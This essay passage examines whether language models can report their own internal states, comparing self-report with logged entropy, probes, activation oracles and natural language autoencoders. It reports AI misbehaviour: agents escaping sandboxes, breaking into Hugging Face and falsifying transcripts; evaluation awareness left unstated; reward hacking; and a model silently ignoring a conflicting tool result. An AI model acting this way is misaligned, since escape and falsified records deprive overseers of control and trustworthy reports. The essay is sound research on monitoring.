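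Detecting the injection did not protect the models either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used other vectors to push five of the models towards wrong answers, and the trained versions gave those answers more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. They suggest that the signal feeds the report without correcting the rest of the computation. Some of the harm came from the training itself. One model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without steering, and Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reports of this kind would be useful only if something outside the model acted on them, for instance by stopping the reply, and if the operator could accept the harm done by the training.

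Dropout is a much simpler case, because a report that is always "off" cannot change any decision.

### Would training reward the ability?

If most of these reports have limited value to users, they are probably also not useful enough to the model for training to produce them unprompted. In pretraining, a model predicts text that people and other systems wrote. Knowing the norm of its own activations would hardly help it guess how a novelist finished a sentence, and it gains far more from understanding people than from understanding itself. Preference training rewards replies that people like. Some sense of uncertainty may help there by discouraging false claims, but a model can hedge when it is unsure without being able to inspect its own processing more widely.

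Learning to report one useful internal quantity would not enable a model to report others. Each attention head copies particular kinds of information from earlier tokens, and there is no reason to expect a head that learned to carry information about uncertainty to carry norms as well. If developers occasionally copied one token's residual stream into the next position and trained a model to count the copies, it would probably learn to do so, but there would be no reason to expect it to get better at reporting entropy.

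A model might also have access to an internal quantity and never mention it. Most of the first-person text in its training data is about somebody else, so its own state doesn't help it predict what a forum user will write after "I feel". It may treat the "I" in an assistant's reply similarly, and predict the next words without using its own state.

The evidence in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that the circuit that lets Gemma notice injected concepts developed during post-training. Training can apparently produce a detector that no one was trying to create. But the detector may not help the model with anything, and could be a side effect of learning some other distinction.

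Introspection is most likely to help in reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model that spends hours on a program has to repeatedly decide whether to continue, change its approach or start again. If it noticed that its processing had become unusual, it might find a mistake before building more work on it. Tracking its progress could also keep it from pursuing an approach that won't work.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which researchers trained reasoning models to predict how often they would solve a problem and how long their solutions would be. The models became more accurate, including on kinds of problem they had not trained on. *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training for meta-awareness made post-training more efficient and improved performance. However, a model could predict its success rate by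 judging how hard the problem looks, as an outside observer would, so these gains show that estimating one's own performance is useful but not that introspection is.

The sceptic can also reply that a model can reread what it has written. It can recognise a fruitless line of argument in a user's essay without introspecting, and it can do the same with its own notes. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) offers some support. It describes a system in which a controller directs other agents through a long task, retrieving their earlier work and writing notes for itself. The controller's judgments ranked candidate solutions by correctness better than the agents' own confidence did. But the controller had more material to work from, so the result is not a clean comparison between reading text and consulting an internal state.

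If a model narrowly chose one program design over another, the finished code may not show that it was unsure. But when the model rereads its transcript with the original prompt in place, it recomputes its predictions at every token, including the ones it was unsure about. An agent that seems to be judging only its text could therefore also be using its own uncertainty. Researchers could test for this by giving the same half-finished work to a different model of similar ability and checking whether it was just as good at spotting where the work had gone wrong.

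## Reading the quantities directly instead of asking the model

An operator who wants to know where an agent was unsure can compute the entropy at each token from the logits the network has already produced, without relying on the agent to notice.

Reading these quantities directly adds very little computation. In the last step of the pass for each token, Microsoft's model compares a vector of 6,656 numbers with 200,019 table entries, and this step alone takes about 1.3 billion multiplications. Calculating the entropy from the resulting logits takes about a million more operations. A norm takes 6,656 multiplications, about as many additions and one square root, so all 157 residual stream norms for a token also take about a million multiplications. The operator can find out whether dropout is on by checking a setting.

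Storage is a bigger problem than arithmetic. Keeping all 157 vectors at two bytes per number takes about 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Keeping only their norms takes less than a kilobyte per token. An operator would compute the norms during the forward pass and discard the vectors. Answering a later question that needed the vectors would mean running the text again.

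Asking the model costs more than reading the quantities directly and gives only an estimate. Suppose a user asks a model about one token of a 2,000-token conversation, with a 40-token question and a 10-token answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's prices as $1 per million tokens for cached input, $10 for new input and $50 for output, so each question would cost about 0.3 cents. Asking separately about every token of a 300-token reply would cost about 87 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for writing the reply. Any reasoning before the answers would add to the cost.

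### Who can read them

Only some people can take these readings.

| Who | Entropy | Activation norms | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, or anyone running an open model | Exact | Exact | A software setting |
| Customer of a closed service | Approximate at best | No access | No access |
| Outside auditor | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
| The model itself | An estimate | An indirect trace | An indirect trace |

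Customers of closed services have been losing access to token probabilities. According to the late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models cannot get token probabilities.

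In July 2025, Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, which let developers see the probability of the chosen token and its main alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). By August 2026, newer models did not return them. The developer J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a fault, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, and was told that Google intended it and that it applied to all "3.X models" (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

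Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software, but the Chinese version of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log probabilities field as always empty.

A service that does return probabilities may show only the most likely tokens, as in the coin-flip experiment with GPT-4.1. If the hidden tokens have a total probability of r and there are V of them, they add between

−r log r and −r log r + r log V

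to the entropy. If the visible tokens account for 99% of the probability and about 200,000 others share the rest, the missing part is between 0.05 and 0.17 nats. That is accurate enough to spot a very uncertain prediction, but not to rank the confident ones.

Other settings can also make log probabilities unavailable. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels found that log probabilities came back empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format. The developer had already turned reasoning off, because OpenAI did not provide log probabilities for reasoning. Their absence is a serious gap for reasoning models, because once the model has settled on a name during reasoning, the entropy of that name in the final reply may be close to zero, with most of the uncertainty in the reasoning.

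Outside auditors can have even less to work with. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, while running a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

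Therefore, neither self-report nor reading the activations was possible. A log of entropies and norms made during the run would still have been available after access to the model ended, but it would have been little help in working out what the agents were trying to do.

### Putting the number in the model's context

A model that cannot access its own entropy could still use it if the surrounding software supplied the number as text. Software already supplies the time this way, which a language model cannot measure. In autumn 2026 OpenAI added an experimental option that gives a model periodic reminders of the current time. No major service appears to give models their entropy.

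Suppose a model writes that Marlowe wrote a play in 1588, and the software records an entropy of 2.1 nats at the date. Before the model starts the next sentence, the software adds a note to the context that the date was more uncertain than 98% of similar words. The model can then look the date up or warn the user. The user gets a better answer, although the model is reading the software's measurement, like the thermometer in Song and colleagues' example, rather than introspecting.

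The operator needs access to the logits, as well as software that can pause the model and insert a note. The note should include a baseline, since "2.1 nats" alone gives the model little to act on. The model also needs training or instructions on how to respond. The software should put the notes in a part of the context where users cannot write, so that they cannot enter false readings.

Choosing when to insert the note is difficult. The software could insert it as soon as the entropy is available, before the sampler draws a token. But the note would change the text the model predicts from, and the new prediction could have a different entropy from the one in the note. If the software waits until the end of the sentence, the number still describes those words accurately, but a user watching the reply appear may already have read them. Constant updates are impractical because a 10-token note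 after every token would make the reply 11 times as long. The LIFT design from Tirosh and colleagues would supply similar information as a vector at every token without lengthening the text, but developers would have to train models to use it.

The model may also ignore a number it is given. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Two methods of analysis suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on that result.

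In that test, the model got the right answer by ignoring the tool, but it never told the user that the two results differed. A model that had already settled on 1588 might also ignore a warning about the date without telling the user. When the right response is simple, such as withholding an answer if entropy is above a set level, the software can apply that rule without relying on the model.

### Trained readers of activations

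Entropy and norms can be computed with formulas, but most of what people want to know about a model cannot. For example, there is no formula for whether a model suspects it is being tested, so researchers have to train something to read that from its activations.

A linear probe takes the least compute. Like a norm, it needs only one multiplication for each entry of the activation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task properly. These probes are efficient enough to run in real time on large numbers of conversations. But a probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, and they need labelled examples to train it.

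Single neurons can sometimes replace a trained probe, provided someone knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

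An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer written questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in, is more flexible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles and found that rephrasing a question could move the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also invented answers. When a query was about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. An oracle can use the question to guess an answer, as the model itself can when a user asks it directly.

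### Turning an activation into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations without needing a question. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

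The researchers take an activation from one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1. They multiply it by a fixed constant and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's starting vector. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, processes this text. A learned formula turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

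An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation vector as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries.

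Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser more when the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ was smaller. At the same time, the reconstructor trained on the verbaliser's descriptions to reduce the same error. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helped keep the descriptions readable.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

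FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Training on summaries typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

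An NLA of this kind cannot report activation norms, because the researchers scaled every activation to length 1 before passing it to the verbaliser. They did this to make training stable. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has rare activations that are far longer than the rest, and these had caused some very large errors in earlier experiments. An NLA might describe uncertainty in words, but the published tests cover topics, plans and beliefs, not entropy in nats. Anyone who can extract the activation can compute its norm, and can usually also get the logits and compute the entropy from them, so asking an NLA for either quantity would be pointless.

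### What the descriptions reveal and get wrong

NLAs are more useful for states that can't be calculated with a formula. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had a fixed idea about the user's native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

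Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each reply and flagged the reply if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of replies in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of replies flagged.

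However, in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own writing did. The replies were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers checked only claims about the text, which they could read. Claims about what the model believed may be more or less accurate.

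Asking the model "Is this a test?" would be much simpler than training an NLA, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. First, a model answering a follow-up question can use the whole conversation, so it may work out that it is in a test even if it had not done so earlier. Second, it may answer dishonestly. The NLA's verbaliser receives only one activation and is rewarded for describing it fully.

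These are reasonable advantages, but the researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser is a powerful language model and could infer things the activation does not contain. Some information might also be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

NLAs also need a lot of compute. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 300-token reply takes about 150,000 tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

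### From research to monitoring

Anthropic has already used NLAs to examine models before release. Its interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). That work includes monitoring a model's activations directly to catch unwanted behaviour during training and after deployment.

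One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes taken harmful actions and tried to hide them.

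Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy this kind of monitoring. Judging by the NLA results, a monitor that reads 50 tokens can miss the important one, and a false description could trigger an investigation of something that never happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

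Measured entropy and norms are exact, so they do not have this weakness. They are unreliable only as evidence of something else, such as an error or an attack.

### Where asking could still help

Asking a model a question needs no preparation, whereas developers have to choose a probe's question in advance and collect examples for it. Suppose an agent abandons an approach after three hours and its operator wants to know why. The reason may involve several considerations that arose at different points, so no single number or activation would contain it. A probe for this question almost certainly doesn't exist, and an NLA could cover only a small part of the transcript, but the operator can still ask the agent. Customers of closed services have even fewer alternatives to asking.

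A report is also hardest to check in these cases, because there is no log or probe to compare it with. A provider could test its model's entropy reports against its own logs and publish the results for customers, but returning the entropy itself would be easier.

Perez and Long propose starting with questions that have known answers, which partly addresses the objection that these quantities can be read directly. If a model's reports of entropy and norms accurately tracked changes to its activations, that would at least show that internal information can reach its answers accurately. But self-report training has so far carried over mainly to similar tasks, so good reports of entropy would be only weak evidence that the model's explanation of a three-hour decision is accurate.

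Honesty is a separate problem. A model has no obvious reason to misreport an activation norm, but it might have a reason to hide that it suspects a test. Accurate answers to harmless questions would not reveal whether it was hiding this.

Operators could get better evidence by checking some of the difficult reports. They could ask many unusual questions, pick a few answers at random, and only then build probes or run experiments to test them, so the model could not know in advance which answers they would check. They could also treat each report as a lead, as Anthropic's researchers treat NLA descriptions, and confirm it by another method before acting on it. A false report would then waste some time, but would be less likely to cause a bad decision.
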